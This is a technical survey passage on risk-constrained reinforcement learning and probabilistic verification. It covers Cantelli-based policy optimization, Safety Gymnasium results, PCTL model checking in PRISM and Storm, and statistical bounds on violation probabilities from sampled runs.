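*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses Cantelli's inequality in Canary, an algorithm designed to enforce a chance constraint. Canary trains on an augmented cost. In general, a training algorithm can handle variance like any other cost if the state includes the cost so far, *y*. A further cost *c* raises the squared total by 2*yc* + *c*², so the expected squared total is the expected sum of ordinary step costs.

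Canary has three tiers of policy update, including steps for recovering when the policy exceeds the risk limit. Tangri and Calliess state that none of the tiers guarantees that the new policy will meet the limit. They tested Canary on the EcoAnt, PointGoal and IcyLake tasks, with risk limits that included 0.02, and measured violation rates two to four times lower than the limits.

This is much less caution than one might expect from the inequality. At ε = 0.02, the Cantelli condition requires a margin of seven standard deviations, and a Gaussian cost would exceed its mean by that much about once in a trillion runs. Rates of around 0.005 to 0.01 therefore suggest that costs were far from Gaussian, that the policies did not fully meet the condition, or both.

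Even so, staying well below a limit can greatly reduce performance. In the delivery example, the best policy with a risk of 0.05 takes 2.13 fast trips on average. The average falls to 0.80 if the risk must be no more than half the limit, and to 0.14 if it must be no more than a quarter.

Cantelli's inequality also requires the true mean and variance. Suppose a policy has a cost of 10,000 in one run out of 1,000 and zero otherwise. A batch of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of not including the bad outcome. The estimated mean and variance would then both be zero, and the policy would appear to meet any limit. The indicator and CVaR estimates from that batch would not reflect the bad outcome either.

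### Results in Safety Gymnasium

Researchers often compare these algorithms in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the navigation tasks, a robot must reach goals or push objects while avoiding hazards, and in the velocity tasks, it must move without exceeding a speed limit. Unsafe steps incur a cost, and the usual limit is an average total cost of 25 per run.

Many papers report only the average cost, even if their algorithm uses a different kind of constraint. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes an algorithm that adjusts λ according to CVaR and had the lowest cost in seven of ten tasks, but Tetteh and Fleming point out that its benchmark tables show average cost. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose algorithms treat violations as lowering the probability that the run continues, also reports average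 cost, for eight tasks. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) examines CVaR after training, but for a quantity measured at each step, such as velocity, so a low CVaR does not limit the total cost of a run.

Wagner and colleagues measure the violation probability directly, as the share of runs with at least one unsafe step. They set the cost budget of the existing algorithms to zero. The table gives some of their results for the harder version of a task in which a simple robot has to reach a series of goals:

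| Algorithm | Average reward | Average cost | Share of runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 0.14 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 0.21 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 0.32 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 0.53 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 0.66 |

The first three would meet the usual budget of 25, yet between 14% and 32% of their runs include a violation. Average cost is an even worse guide to how many runs include a violation when comparing different tasks. PPO-Lagrangian had a higher average cost in a driving task (22) than in a hopping task (2.9), but violations occurred in a smaller share of its driving runs (14%) than of its hopping runs (42%).

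Tetteh and Fleming measured the average cost of the worst 10% of runs (CVaR) and called a policy safe if this was at most 25. On one navigation task, they tried four families of stricter or tail-aware methods, including one that adds the remaining budget to the state and one that predicts the quantiles of future cost. None of the settings they compared after training met the limit. As the penalties grew, reward fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130.

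Velocity tasks were much easier. Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm met the CVaR limit in every training run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. WCSAC met it on two of the four. Ordinary Lagrangian training also produced safe policies when Tetteh and Fleming gave it a lower cost budget, though they tried this with only one training run per setting.

They suggest the difference comes from how often a policy can be both safe and successful. On one navigation task, only 7% of their algorithm's runs stayed within the budget. Changing the estimator does not help if the policy cannot find safe ways to do the task. Their CVaR figures are rough because each comes from the ten worst of 100 test runs.

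Outside Safety Gymnasium, He and colleagues report both collision rates and average cost for a navigating robot. Their policy collided in 1.7% of runs, compared with 4.0% for an algorithm that limits average cost and 12% for WCSAC. The algorithm that limits average cost had a lower average cost than their policy (1.17 against 1.52), so the ranking of these two depends on the measure used. But the gap between 1.7% and 4.0% is small compared with the reported standard deviations of 4.9 points, and may be due to chance.

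### Guarantees before and after training ends

A claim that an algorithm satisfies a risk limit can mean that the limit holds after infinitely many updates, throughout training, or for the final trained network, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Chow and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies in finite MDPs. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result, that the latest policy approaches a global optimum that meets the constraints. This rules out the endless switching in the delivery example. But the proof assumes, roughly, that a policy which no small change can improve is already close to the best one, and this is hard to establish for a large neural network. Neither result shows that the policy meets the constraints when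 an engineer stops training.

Guarantees during training usually concern an expected value. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safe learning as choosing only policies whose expected cost is within the budget. A theorem by Mestres and colleagues also covers chance constraints. If each update uses enough runs, the probability of violating the constraint stays close to the limit throughout training with high probability, apart from an error due to bias in the estimates.

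The number of runs needed for each update can be enormous. For a network with 10,000 parameters, 1,000 updates, an estimation error of 0.01 and an overall confidence error α of 0.05, the formula from Mestres and colleagues requires about 4 billion runs per update if each run contributes at most 1 to each component of the gradient. They say that their experiments do not meet the theorem's requirements. In a squatting task for a humanoid robot, their algorithm had fewer runs with violations during training than CPO or PPO-Lagrangian, but the theorem does not guarantee this experimental result.

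An engineer needs fresh test runs to find out whether the finished network meets the risk constraint. Training runs come from earlier versions of the network, and the final update may have made it less safe. Many policies also add random variation to their actions during training, which engineers often remove afterwards. Tetteh and Fleming, for example, test the network's average action, and the resulting policy can have a different violation probability from the policy used in training.

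Selecting the best of several trained networks can also make the risk look lower than it is. Suppose an engineer saves ten versions of a network, each with a true violation probability of 0.05, and tests each on 100 runs. There is a 72% chance that at least one version has two violations or fewer. If the engineer keeps the version with the fewest violations, its estimated risk will therefore probably be 0.02 or less, although it is no safer than the others. Estimating the risk from new runs of the chosen version removes this bias.

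Lu and Yi build such a test into a second algorithm, which trains a randomised policy from sampled runs without estimating transition probabilities. Training targets a violation probability of ε − 2ρ, where ρ is a safety margin. The algorithm then freezes the network, runs it again and accepts it only if the measured violation rate is at most ε − ρ/2; otherwise it returns "unresolved". With ρ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the test takes about 74,000 runs. The safety guarantee comes entirely from this test, since their training theorem does not ensure that the network will pass.

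## Probabilistic temporal logic and exact model checking

With a complete model and a precise statement of the event to avoid, an engineer can calculate a policy's violation probability instead of estimating it from test runs. Engineers often write this statement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson (1994) introduced in *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability*.

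### Writing prohibitions in PCTL

PCTL builds on labels, such as "crash", that are true in some states and false in others. Its temporal operators describe what happens along a run:

- X *a* ("next"): *a* is true in the next state.
- *a* U *b* ("until"): *b* is true at some point, and *a* is true in every state before that.
- *a* U≤*k* *b* ("bounded until"): the same, but *b* must become true within *k* steps.
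- F *a* ("eventually"): *a* is true at some point.
- G *a* ("always"): *a* is true in every state.

F and G can have step limits too. The probability operator P turns a statement about runs into one about a state. For example, P≤0.05 [F crash] is true in a state if runs that start there reach a crash with probability at most 0.05. In an MDP, this bound has to hold under every policy.

| Prohibition | Formula |
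|---|---|
| Do not crash (risk limit 0.05) | P≤0.05 [F crash] |
| Do not crash within the first 100 steps (risk limit 0.01) | P≤0.01 [F≤100 crash] |
| Do not delete the files before backing them up (risk limit 0.001) | P≤0.001 [¬backup U delete] |
| Do not enter a state from which the chance of a crash within ten steps can exceed 0.2 (risk limit 0.01) | P≤0.01 [F ¬P≤0.2 [F≤10 crash]] |

The deadline in the second formula is measured in model steps, not minutes. If an engineer refines the model so that each delivery takes three steps instead of one, the same formula covers only a third as many deliveries.

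In the third formula, a run is a violation if it reaches a "delete" state with no earlier state labelled "backup". An agent that never deletes anything therefore complies. So does one that makes a backup, changes the files for a month and then deletes them, unless the modeller removes the label when the backup goes out of date.

The fourth formula has one P inside another, and limits how often the agent gets into a dangerous position, whether or not it then crashes. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues warn in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* that such formulas can be subtle, because each P is evaluated separately over all policies. Replacing ¬P≤0.2 with P>0.2 changes the meaning, because P>0.2 is true only in states where every policy has a crash probability above 0.2. The formula would then not count a state as dangerous if a careful policy is safe there but a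 careless one is not.

The software checks a formula from the inside out. For the fourth formula, it first finds and labels the states that satisfy the inner P, then treats that label like any other. According to Forejt and colleagues, checking takes time polynomial in the size of the model and linear in the size of the formula, if step limits do not count towards the formula's size.

### One delivery with retries

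Suppose a delivery attempt can now also fail harmlessly, in which case the agent returns to the depot and tries again. A fast attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, leads to a retry with probability 0.08 and ends in a crash with probability 0.02. For a slow attempt, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001.

Let *x* be the probability that an agent that always takes the fast route eventually crashes. It either crashes on the first attempt or returns to the depot, where its chance of a crash is *x* again:

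*x* = 0.02 + 0.08*x*, so *x* = 0.02/0.92 = 0.0217.

For the slow route, *x* = 0.001 + 0.499*x*, so *x* = 0.001/0.501 ≈ 0.0020. Retries hardly change the fast route's risk but double the slow route's, because an agent taking the slow route needs about two attempts per delivery.

A larger Markov chain has one such equation for each state:

*x*(*s*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*) · *x*(*s*′),

with *x* = 1 in bad states and *x* = 0 in states that cannot lead to a bad state. In an MDP, the right-hand side also takes the maximum or the minimum over the available actions, which gives the highest or lowest probability that any policy can produce.

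The agent could also change routes between attempts or toss a coin each time, so it has infinitely many policies. Forejt and colleagues explain that some policy that always takes the same action in a given state attains the maximum probability, and another such policy attains the minimum. The agent has a choice in only one state, so there are two such policies to compare, and the maximum is 0.0217 and the minimum 0.0020. An agent that tries the fast route once and then switches to the slow one has a crash probability of 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.0020 ≈ 0.0202, which lies between them.

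Every policy meets a crash-probability limit of 0.03, and none meets a limit of 0.001. The slow policy meets a limit of 0.01, but P≤0.01 [F crash] is false because it requires every policy to meet that limit.

A bound on the maximum probability covers any agent whose policy is unknown, whether a neural network, a human driver or a saboteur, as long as its only options are the actions in the model. But the bound can be very pessimistic, because it also covers policies that use information the agent does not have. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, compare this to the code-breaking game Mastermind, which is trivial for a player who can see the secret code. Partially observable MDPs avoid the problem by letting a policy depend only on what the agent can observe. In their survey *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, Andriushchenko,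 Bork and colleagues (2024) describe the software for such models as in its infancy.

### Value iteration and when to stop

Linear programming can solve the reachability equations exactly, but Forejt and colleagues found it too slow for the large models common in verification. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), most tools use value iteration instead. This method starts with a value of 1 in bad states and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly recalculates each state's value from those of its successors. For the fast policy, the value at the depot goes from 0 to 0.02, 0.0216, 0.02173 and so on.

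After *n* updates, each value is the probability of reaching a bad state within *n* steps. A formula with a deadline of 100 steps therefore needs exactly 100 updates. Without a deadline, the values only approach the answer, so the software needs a stopping rule. By default, PRISM stops when no value changes by more than one part in a million between updates.

Value iteration can stop with an error larger than its threshold, because a small change between iterations does not mean that the answer is close. In one of Forejt and colleagues' examples, value iteration with a threshold of 0.001 stops at 0.7485, which is 0.0015 below the true probability of 0.75.

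The error can be far worse when runs are long. Suppose an agent crashes with probability 10⁻⁷ in each step, finishes with probability 10⁻⁷ and otherwise carries on. By symmetry, its chance of a crash is 0.5. The first update gives 10⁻⁷, so a rule that stops when values change by less than 10⁻⁶ would stop immediately and report a risk five million times too low. A rule based on relative change, with the same threshold, would stop after about 910,000 updates and report 0.083. PRISM would give an error message first, since it allows only 10,000 updates by default. Value iteration from zero approaches the probability from below, so stopping early underestimates the risk.

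Interval iteration fixes this by running a second calculation that starts from 1 instead of 0 and approaches the answer from above. For the agent that always takes the fast route, the two calculations give:

| Updates | From below | From above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.0216 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.02173 | 0.02224 |
| 4 | 0.02174 | 0.02178 |

The true value always lies between the two bounds, so the software can stop when the gap is small enough. An engineer who only wants to know whether the policy meets a limit of 0.03 has the answer after two updates. In the example with probabilities of 10⁻⁷, interval iteration needs about 69 million updates to narrow the gap to 10⁻⁶, but it does not report a wrong answer.

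The upper calculation can get stuck if the agent can stay in the same place forever. Suppose the agent at the depot can also wait, which leaves the state unchanged. The equation for the maximum then includes *x* itself among the options, so *x* = 1 is a solution, and a calculation that starts from 1 stays there. The correct answer is the smallest solution, 0.0217. To avoid getting stuck, interval iteration first finds every group of states in which a policy can remain forever (an end component) and merges each group into one state.

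### Checking the model checker

Rounding errors and software bugs can make a model checker's result wrong. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) have the model checker produce a certificate, a short proof that a separate program can check. For an upper bound, the certificate lists a claimed value for each state. If recalculating each state's value from the claimed values of its successors never gives a number larger than the one claimed, every claimed value is a valid upper bound.

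For example, suppose the software reports an upper bound of 0.022 on the maximum crash probability for a delivery. A fast attempt gives 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.022 = 0.02176, and a slow attempt gives 0.001 + 0.499 × 0.022 = 0.01198. Neither exceeds 0.022, so the bound holds for every policy. A bound of 0.021 fails the check because the fast attempt gives 0.02168. Lower bounds require additional information because a policy might appear to make progress towards a state it never reaches.

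Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that their certificate checker is sound. They tested the method on 447 problems with a 15-minute time limit. Ordinary interval iteration often produced invalid certificates, probably because of rounding, but either a version that compensated for rounding or an exact method that used fractions solved and certified 396 of the problems. The proof does not cover the step that turns a model description into an MDP, so a bug there could still lead to a valid certificate for the wrong model.

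### Requirements that depend on the past

Some requirements depend on events that the current state does not record. Forejt and colleagues give the example of a system that must issue a warning before it shuts down. After detecting a fault, it issues the warning with probability 0.8 and otherwise skips it. Both paths lead to the same "about to shut down" state, which does not show whether the system issued the warning.

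The solution is to combine the model with an automaton, a small machine that follows the run and remembers how far the requirement has progressed. Here it has three states:

1. Neither event has happened yet.
2. The warning came first, so the requirement is met.
3. The shutdown came first, so the requirement is violated.

Each state of the combined model (the product) pairs a system state with an automaton state. The "about to shut down" state becomes two states, one with a warning and one without. A violation now means reaching any pair that contains the automaton's third state, so the reachability equations apply again and give a probability of 0.2. The safety bit and the remaining budget, which planners add to the state for chance constraints, work the same way.

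PCTL's until operator can also express this simple order of events. An automaton can do more, such as count. An automaton that forbids a third near miss needs four states, one each for zero, one, two, and three or more near misses. The product can then have up to four times as many states as the original model.

Engineers usually write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which allows combinations of temporal operators inside a single P, and the software builds the automaton. PRISM's *The P operator* gives the example P=? [F G ("error" & !"repair")] for computing the probability that an error occurs and is never repaired. No finite part of a run can show whether an error will stay unrepaired, because a repair might still come later. The software therefore finds end components of the product in which the agent can remain forever with the error unrepaired, and calculates the probability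 of reaching one.

In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Andriushchenko and colleagues recall that around 2013, PRISM turned one fairness requirement into an automaton with four states. Two such requirements together produced more than ten thousand states, and the calculation for three did not finish within a week. Newer translation methods have largely solved this problem for formulas of practical size.

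### A model and a query in PRISM

PRISM's input language describes a model with variables and commands. Each command has a condition, followed by the possible updates and their probabilities. Here is the agent with ten deliveries and retries:

```
mdp

module agent
  done    : [0..10] init 0;
  crashed : bool init false;

  [fast] !crashed & done<10 -> 0.9:(done'=done+1)
           + 0.08:(done'=done) + 0.02:(crashed'=true);
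  [slow] !crashed & done<10 -> 0.5:(done'=done+1)
           + 0.499:(done'=done) + 0.001:(crashed'=true);
  [stop] crashed | done=10 -> (done'=done);
endmodule

rewards "fast_attempts"
  [fast] true : 1;
endrewards
```

The following query asks for the highest crash probability under any policy:

```
Pmax=? [ F crashed ]
```

The answer is 0.197, and the same query with Pmin gives 0.020. The model has 21 reachable states, eleven for the possible numbers of completed deliveries (zero to ten) and ten for the crashes, because the variable *done* keeps its value after a crash.

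PRISM can also output a policy that attains the maximum or minimum. A policy with the highest crash probability shows an engineer how the worst case could happen. Extracting a policy takes care when the aim is to maximise the probability of reaching a state. Suppose the agent can wait at the depot and wants to maximise its chance of completing a delivery. Waiting does not reduce that chance, so it ties with the best route, and a program that chose arbitrarily between them could return a policy that waits forever. Forejt and colleagues avoid this by changing the chosen action only when another is strictly better.

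Finding the best policy under a risk limit takes a different kind of query, which PRISM's *Multi-objective properties* describes:

```
multi(R{"fast_attempts"}max=? [ C ], P<=0.05 [ F crashed ])
```

This query computes the largest expected number of fast attempts among policies with a crash probability of at most 0.05. The answer is about 1.69, which is lower than the 2.13 fast trips in the version without retries because retries on the slow route use up some of the permitted risk. PRISM can solve the problem with a linear program, like the one for chance constraints, or with a series of simpler value-iteration problems.

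On its own, P<=0.05 [ F crashed ] requires every policy to meet the limit and is false for this model, but inside multi(...) it requires only that some policy meet it. A positive answer therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent following a different policy meets the limit. PRISM does not offer interval iteration for these queries, so an engineer with a strict limit should extract the policy, build its induced Markov chain and check the chain separately.

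### Storm and the choice of engine

Storm reads PRISM's modeling language and most of its property language, so it can run the delivery model too. It also accepts other formats, including dynamic fault trees, which reliability engineers use to describe how parts fail and combine to make a system fail. Storm now supports LTL, which Hensel and colleagues listed among its missing features in 2020. The current version, 1.13.0, came out in May 2026.

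Both programs can compute expected costs and long-run averages as well as probabilities. Storm can also compute the probability of reaching a goal before the accumulated cost exceeds a bound, which a chance constraint on total cost requires. Its Python interface lets researchers connect it to other software, including trained neural networks.

The user can choose between several engines, which differ mainly in how they store the model:

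- Explicit engines list every state and transition. Storm's *Engines* recommends its version, called sparse, for models of moderate size that need many updates.
- Symbolic engines use decision diagrams, which store repeated patterns only once. PRISM's *Computation engines* notes that they can handle extremely large models if these are regular, but often do badly when a model contains many different probabilities.
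- Hybrid engines store the model as a decision diagram and do the numerical work with ordinary arrays. This is PRISM's default.
- Storm's exploration engine builds only the part of the model that affects the answer most.

Storm has another engine for gigantic or infinite models. It starts with a coarse approximation and refines it until the approximation settles the question.

### State explosion

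A system of *n* components with *k* states each can have up to *k*ⁿ states. This growth, called state explosion, is the main obstacle to exact model checking. In the version without retries, a delivery agent has 12 states. Two agents have 144 joint states, and ten have 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion. Storing one eight-byte value for each of those 62 billion states would take about 495 gigabytes.

According to PRISM's manual, the hybrid engine can handle between 10⁷ and 10⁸ states on a typical PC. Seven delivery agents, with 36 million states, would fall within that range, but eight, with 430 million, would exceed it.

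An engineer can often avoid the explosion by leaving out distinctions that do not matter. If the ten agents are interchangeable, the model only needs to record how many are in each of the 12 states, which reduces 62 billion states to 352,716. Storm can also merge states that behave identically, a technique called bisimulation minimisation. If the agents do not affect each other, the engineer can check one agent and combine the results with ordinary probability theory.

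The number of states is only a rough guide to the running time. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared tools on 20 problems about long-run average rewards, using a virtual machine with 8 GB of memory. Storm took 1.3 seconds on a wireless-network model with 284,446 states, but 42 seconds on another with 119,305. PET, a tool that explores only part of the model, was slightly faster than Storm on the second model. But on a consensus-protocol model with 104,576 states, PET took 75 minutes and Storm took five seconds.

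One reason for such differences is the number of updates. In Forejt and colleagues' older tests, value iteration needed 825 updates for a wireless-network model with 1.6 million states and 70,681 for a consensus protocol with a tenth as many states. The protocol's participants toss coins until they agree, so its runs can be very long.

Producing certificates takes extra computation. Chatterjee and colleagues could usually produce one within a minute for models with up to 10⁵ states, but usually ran out of time above 10⁷. Those sizes are reasonable for a communication protocol or a board game such as Orchard but far too small for a robot, since ten sensor readings rounded to 100 levels each give 10²⁰ combinations. When a model is too large to build, PRISM can estimate the probability from simulated runs, which is less accurate.

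## Statistical model checking: bounds from sampled runs

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of a violation from sampled runs. An engineer samples *n* runs, checks the requirement on each and counts the violations, *k*. A formula turns *n* and *k* into a bound on the violation probability that is false with probability at most α, the confidence error. Younes and Simmons's method in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* requires only a way to generate sample runs, which can come from a PRISM model, a physics simulator or the system itself. All such bounds assume that the runs are independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the system.

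The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, compare this to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on the sample size, not the population size. Checking ten delivery agents with 62 billion joint states takes no more runs than checking one agent, although each run takes longer to simulate.

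### How many runs

Okamoto proved a widely used bound in 1959. As Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, explain, the share of violations lies within *w* of the true probability, with confidence error at most α, if

*n* ≥ ln(2/α) / (2*w*²).

For *w* = 0.01 and α = 0.05, this gives 18,445 runs. A precision of 0.001 takes a hundred times as many. (Okamoto's bound is a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, so many papers use that name.)

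The Clopper–Pearson interval needs fewer runs because it uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the largest violation probability at which *k* or fewer violations would still have a chance of at least α/2, and its lower end is the smallest at which *k* or more would. A precision of 0.01 takes at most 9,701 runs, with the worst case occurring when half the runs contain violations. The interval is much narrower when violations are rare.

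Only the upper end of the confidence interval matters for a risk limit, so the engineer can assign all of α to it. Suppose the slow delivery agent crashes in ten of 1,000 runs. At 95% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound of 0.017 on its crash probability, while the one-sided version of Okamoto's formula gives 0.049.

Many programs use neither method. The textbook interval relies on a normal approximation and has zero width when a sample contains no violations. If the true probability of a violation is 0.001, 37% of samples of 1,000 runs contain none, and the interval then excludes the true value. Budde and colleagues found that only two of the ten tools that let the user set a precision had a sound default method for probabilities. According to PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking*, the tool's default for estimating a probability is an interval based on Student's *t*-distribution,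 but the user can instead select a method based on the Okamoto–Hoeffding formula.

### When no run fails

If a system's violation probability is above ε, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives the zero-failure rule:

*n* = ln α / ln(1 − ε),

which is roughly 3/ε for α = 0.05.

| Risk limit ε | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
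|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

The 95% confidence level describes the test, not any one system. A system whose probability of harm exceeds the limit passes at most 5% of the time, so a laboratory that tests 20 systems just over the limit should expect about one to pass.

Systems whose true risk is below the limit often fail a test that permits no violations. A system with half the permitted risk has only a 22% chance of passing, and a 90% chance requires a true risk of about 1/28 of the limit. An engineer who expects an occasional violation can plan a longer test that permits one, which takes 4,742 runs for ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence.

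### What counts as a separate run

Suppose an engineer tests a robot on 30 maps, 100 times each, and sees no violations. If randomness within each run decides whether the robot fails, these are 3,000 draws and support a limit of 0.001. If the map alone decides it, repeat runs on the same map add nothing, so the engineer has only 30 draws, which support a limit of 0.095. This limit also requires the maps to be a random sample of the places where the robot will work.

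The order in which results arrive can also bias a test. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that runs with a violation usually take a different amount of time to simulate than runs without one. If several computers share the work and the engineer stops after the first 3,000 results, the quicker kind of run is overrepresented. A crash ends a delivery run early, so the test would overstate the risk of crashes, but it would understate the risk of faults that take a long time to develop.

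### Demonstrating very high reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for aircraft control. A system with this failure probability runs for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the expected wait for the first failure is still 114 years. The zero-failure rule requires about three times as many hours of testing for 95% confidence.

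Extrapolating from debugging progress does not help much. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Testing faster than real time can help if the system receives few inputs. By the same calculation, a system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing if each input takes a tenth of a second to check. But flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate would be no faster than real time.

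Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' fatality rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years, because it requires about 96 fatalities. For reported injuries, which are 70 times as common, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough.

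The time required depends on the size of the fleet. At the same speed, 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in 46 days. But a fleet that large is closer to a commercial service than a trial, which means much of the evidence would be collected after the decision it was supposed to inform.

### Stopping early

Checking results as they come in and stopping once they are good enough can raise the confidence error above its stated level. Suppose an engineer plans 2,995 clean runs for a limit of 0.001, sees one violation and extends the test to a total of 4,742 runs, which permits one violation. Each test alone has a confidence error of 0.05, but the combined procedure passes a system with a risk of exactly 0.001 about 7.6% of the time, because the system has two chances to pass. Recalculating a Clopper–Pearson interval after every run and stopping when it is narrow enough also raises the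 error. Budde and colleagues found that UPPAAL SMC, a widely used tool, does this by default.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows a check after every run. Younes and Simmons use it to decide whether a probability is above or below a threshold. The engineer first chooses an indifference region around the threshold, within which either answer is acceptable. For a risk limit of 0.05, it might run from 0.03 to 0.07. After each run, the test updates the ratio

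*L* = P(results if the risk is 0.07) / P(results if the risk is 0.03).

*L* starts at 1. A crash multiplies it by 0.07/0.03 = 2.33, and a clean run multiplies it by 0.93/0.97 = 0.959. If each kind of wrong answer is allowed a probability of 0.05, the test rejects the system when *L* reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and accepts it when *L* falls to 1/19.

Suppose the all-fast delivery agent, whose true risk is 0.183, crashes in runs 3, 7, 8 and 13. *L* is 10.3 after the third crash and 20.3 after the fourth, so the test stops at run 13 and rejects the agent. An agent that never crashes passes after 70 runs, and each crash adds about 20 to the number of clean runs needed to pass. For the all-slow agent, whose risk is 0.010, the test takes about 90 runs on average. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error probabilities would need about 300.

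The test saves the fewest runs when the true risk is close to the limit, and the number of runs has no fixed maximum. An agent with a risk of 0.06 lies in the indifference region and may pass, so acceptance does not establish that the risk is below 0.05. If 0.05 is a strict limit, the engineer should make it the upper end of the region. For a strict limit of 0.001, the whole region has to fit between 0 and 0.001, which makes the test far longer.

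Requirements with one probability operator inside another take even more computation to check. To check a limit on how often the agent enters a state with a high chance of a crash, the program has to start a new batch of runs from the states the agent visits. If the outer test needs 1,000 runs and each inner test needs 1,000, the total is at least a million.

### Average costs and rare large losses

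Counting violations works for a chance constraint on total cost, because each run either exceeds the loss limit *d* or does not. The average loss is harder to bound, since a sample can miss the losses that affect it most. Budde and colleagues give an example in which an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 determines the average. With 500 runs, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true average only 39% of the time.

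They recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the whole distribution of costs at once. With probability at least 1 − α, the true probability of exceeding any cost level is within √(ln(2/α)/(2*n*)) of the share observed in *n* runs. This margin is 0.043 for 1,000 runs and α = 0.05. To get an upper bound on the average, the engineer assumes that 4.3% of runs have the highest possible cost. If all 1,000 runs cost 10 but the highest possible cost is 10,000, the upper bound is 439. The same calculation gives an upper bound of about 8,600 on the CVaR at ε = 0.05.

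If no maximum cost is known, sampling can provide only a lower bound on the average. A lower bound is useful for rewards because it guarantees a level of performance, but a limit on harm needs an upper bound.

### Simulating rare events

Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ with a standard deviation of 10% takes about 100 million ordinary runs. Two techniques can reduce this number greatly.

Importance sampling makes the rare event more common in the simulator and corrects for the change afterwards. If the model gives a transition the probability P(*s*′ | *s*) and the simulator uses Q(*s*′ | *s*) instead, each violating run counts as

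Π P(*s*′ | *s*) / Q(*s*′ | *s*)

violations, where the product runs over all its transitions. Suppose a violation requires one fault with a probability of 10⁻⁶. If the simulator raises this to 0.1, each violation has a weight of 10⁻⁵, and 900 runs give a standard deviation of 10%. The method requires the true transition probabilities, at least for the transitions that the simulator changes.

A poor choice of Q can hide failures. Suppose the system can fail through fault A, with a probability of 10⁻⁶, or through fault B, with a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁶. An engineer who knows only about A raises its probability to 0.5 and leaves B alone. A sample of 1,000 runs will contain about 500 failures from A, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and has a 99.5% chance of containing none from B. Without B, the estimate will be about 10⁻⁶, with an apparent standard deviation of 3%, although the true probability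 is 10⁻⁵. The method is still correct on average, because in the rare samples where B occurs, the estimate jumps to about 200 times the true value.

Splitting copies runs that get closer to a violation, without changing the system's transition probabilities. The engineer defines levels of increasing danger, such as shorter distances to an obstacle. Whenever a run reaches a new level, the program saves its state and starts several new runs from there. If there are three stages, each with a 0.01 chance of reaching the next level, and the last level is a violation, the probability of a violation is 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶. With 10,000 runs per stage, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 17% of the true probability, provided all states at the same level are equally likely to lead to a violation. Ordinary simulation would need about 34 million runs for the same precision.

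Splitting can miss failures too. Suppose only one in 1,000 of the runs that reach the first level is on ice when it gets there, and only those runs can go on to crash. About 100 of the 10,000 runs reach that level, and there is a 90% chance that none of them is on ice. If none is, starting thousands of copies from those 100 states cannot produce a crash. With either technique, a small estimated error is evidence of safety only if the engineer has already identified the main ways the system can fail.

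### Requirements without a deadline

A run of 100 steps shows whether the agent crashed within 100 steps. If the requirement is that the agent never crashes, a crash-free run of any length doesn't show whether it would have crashed later. PRISM stops each run after 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if the outcome is undecided. For an agent that crashes with probability 10⁻⁷ per step and finishes with the same probability, 99.8% of runs would be undecided at that point.

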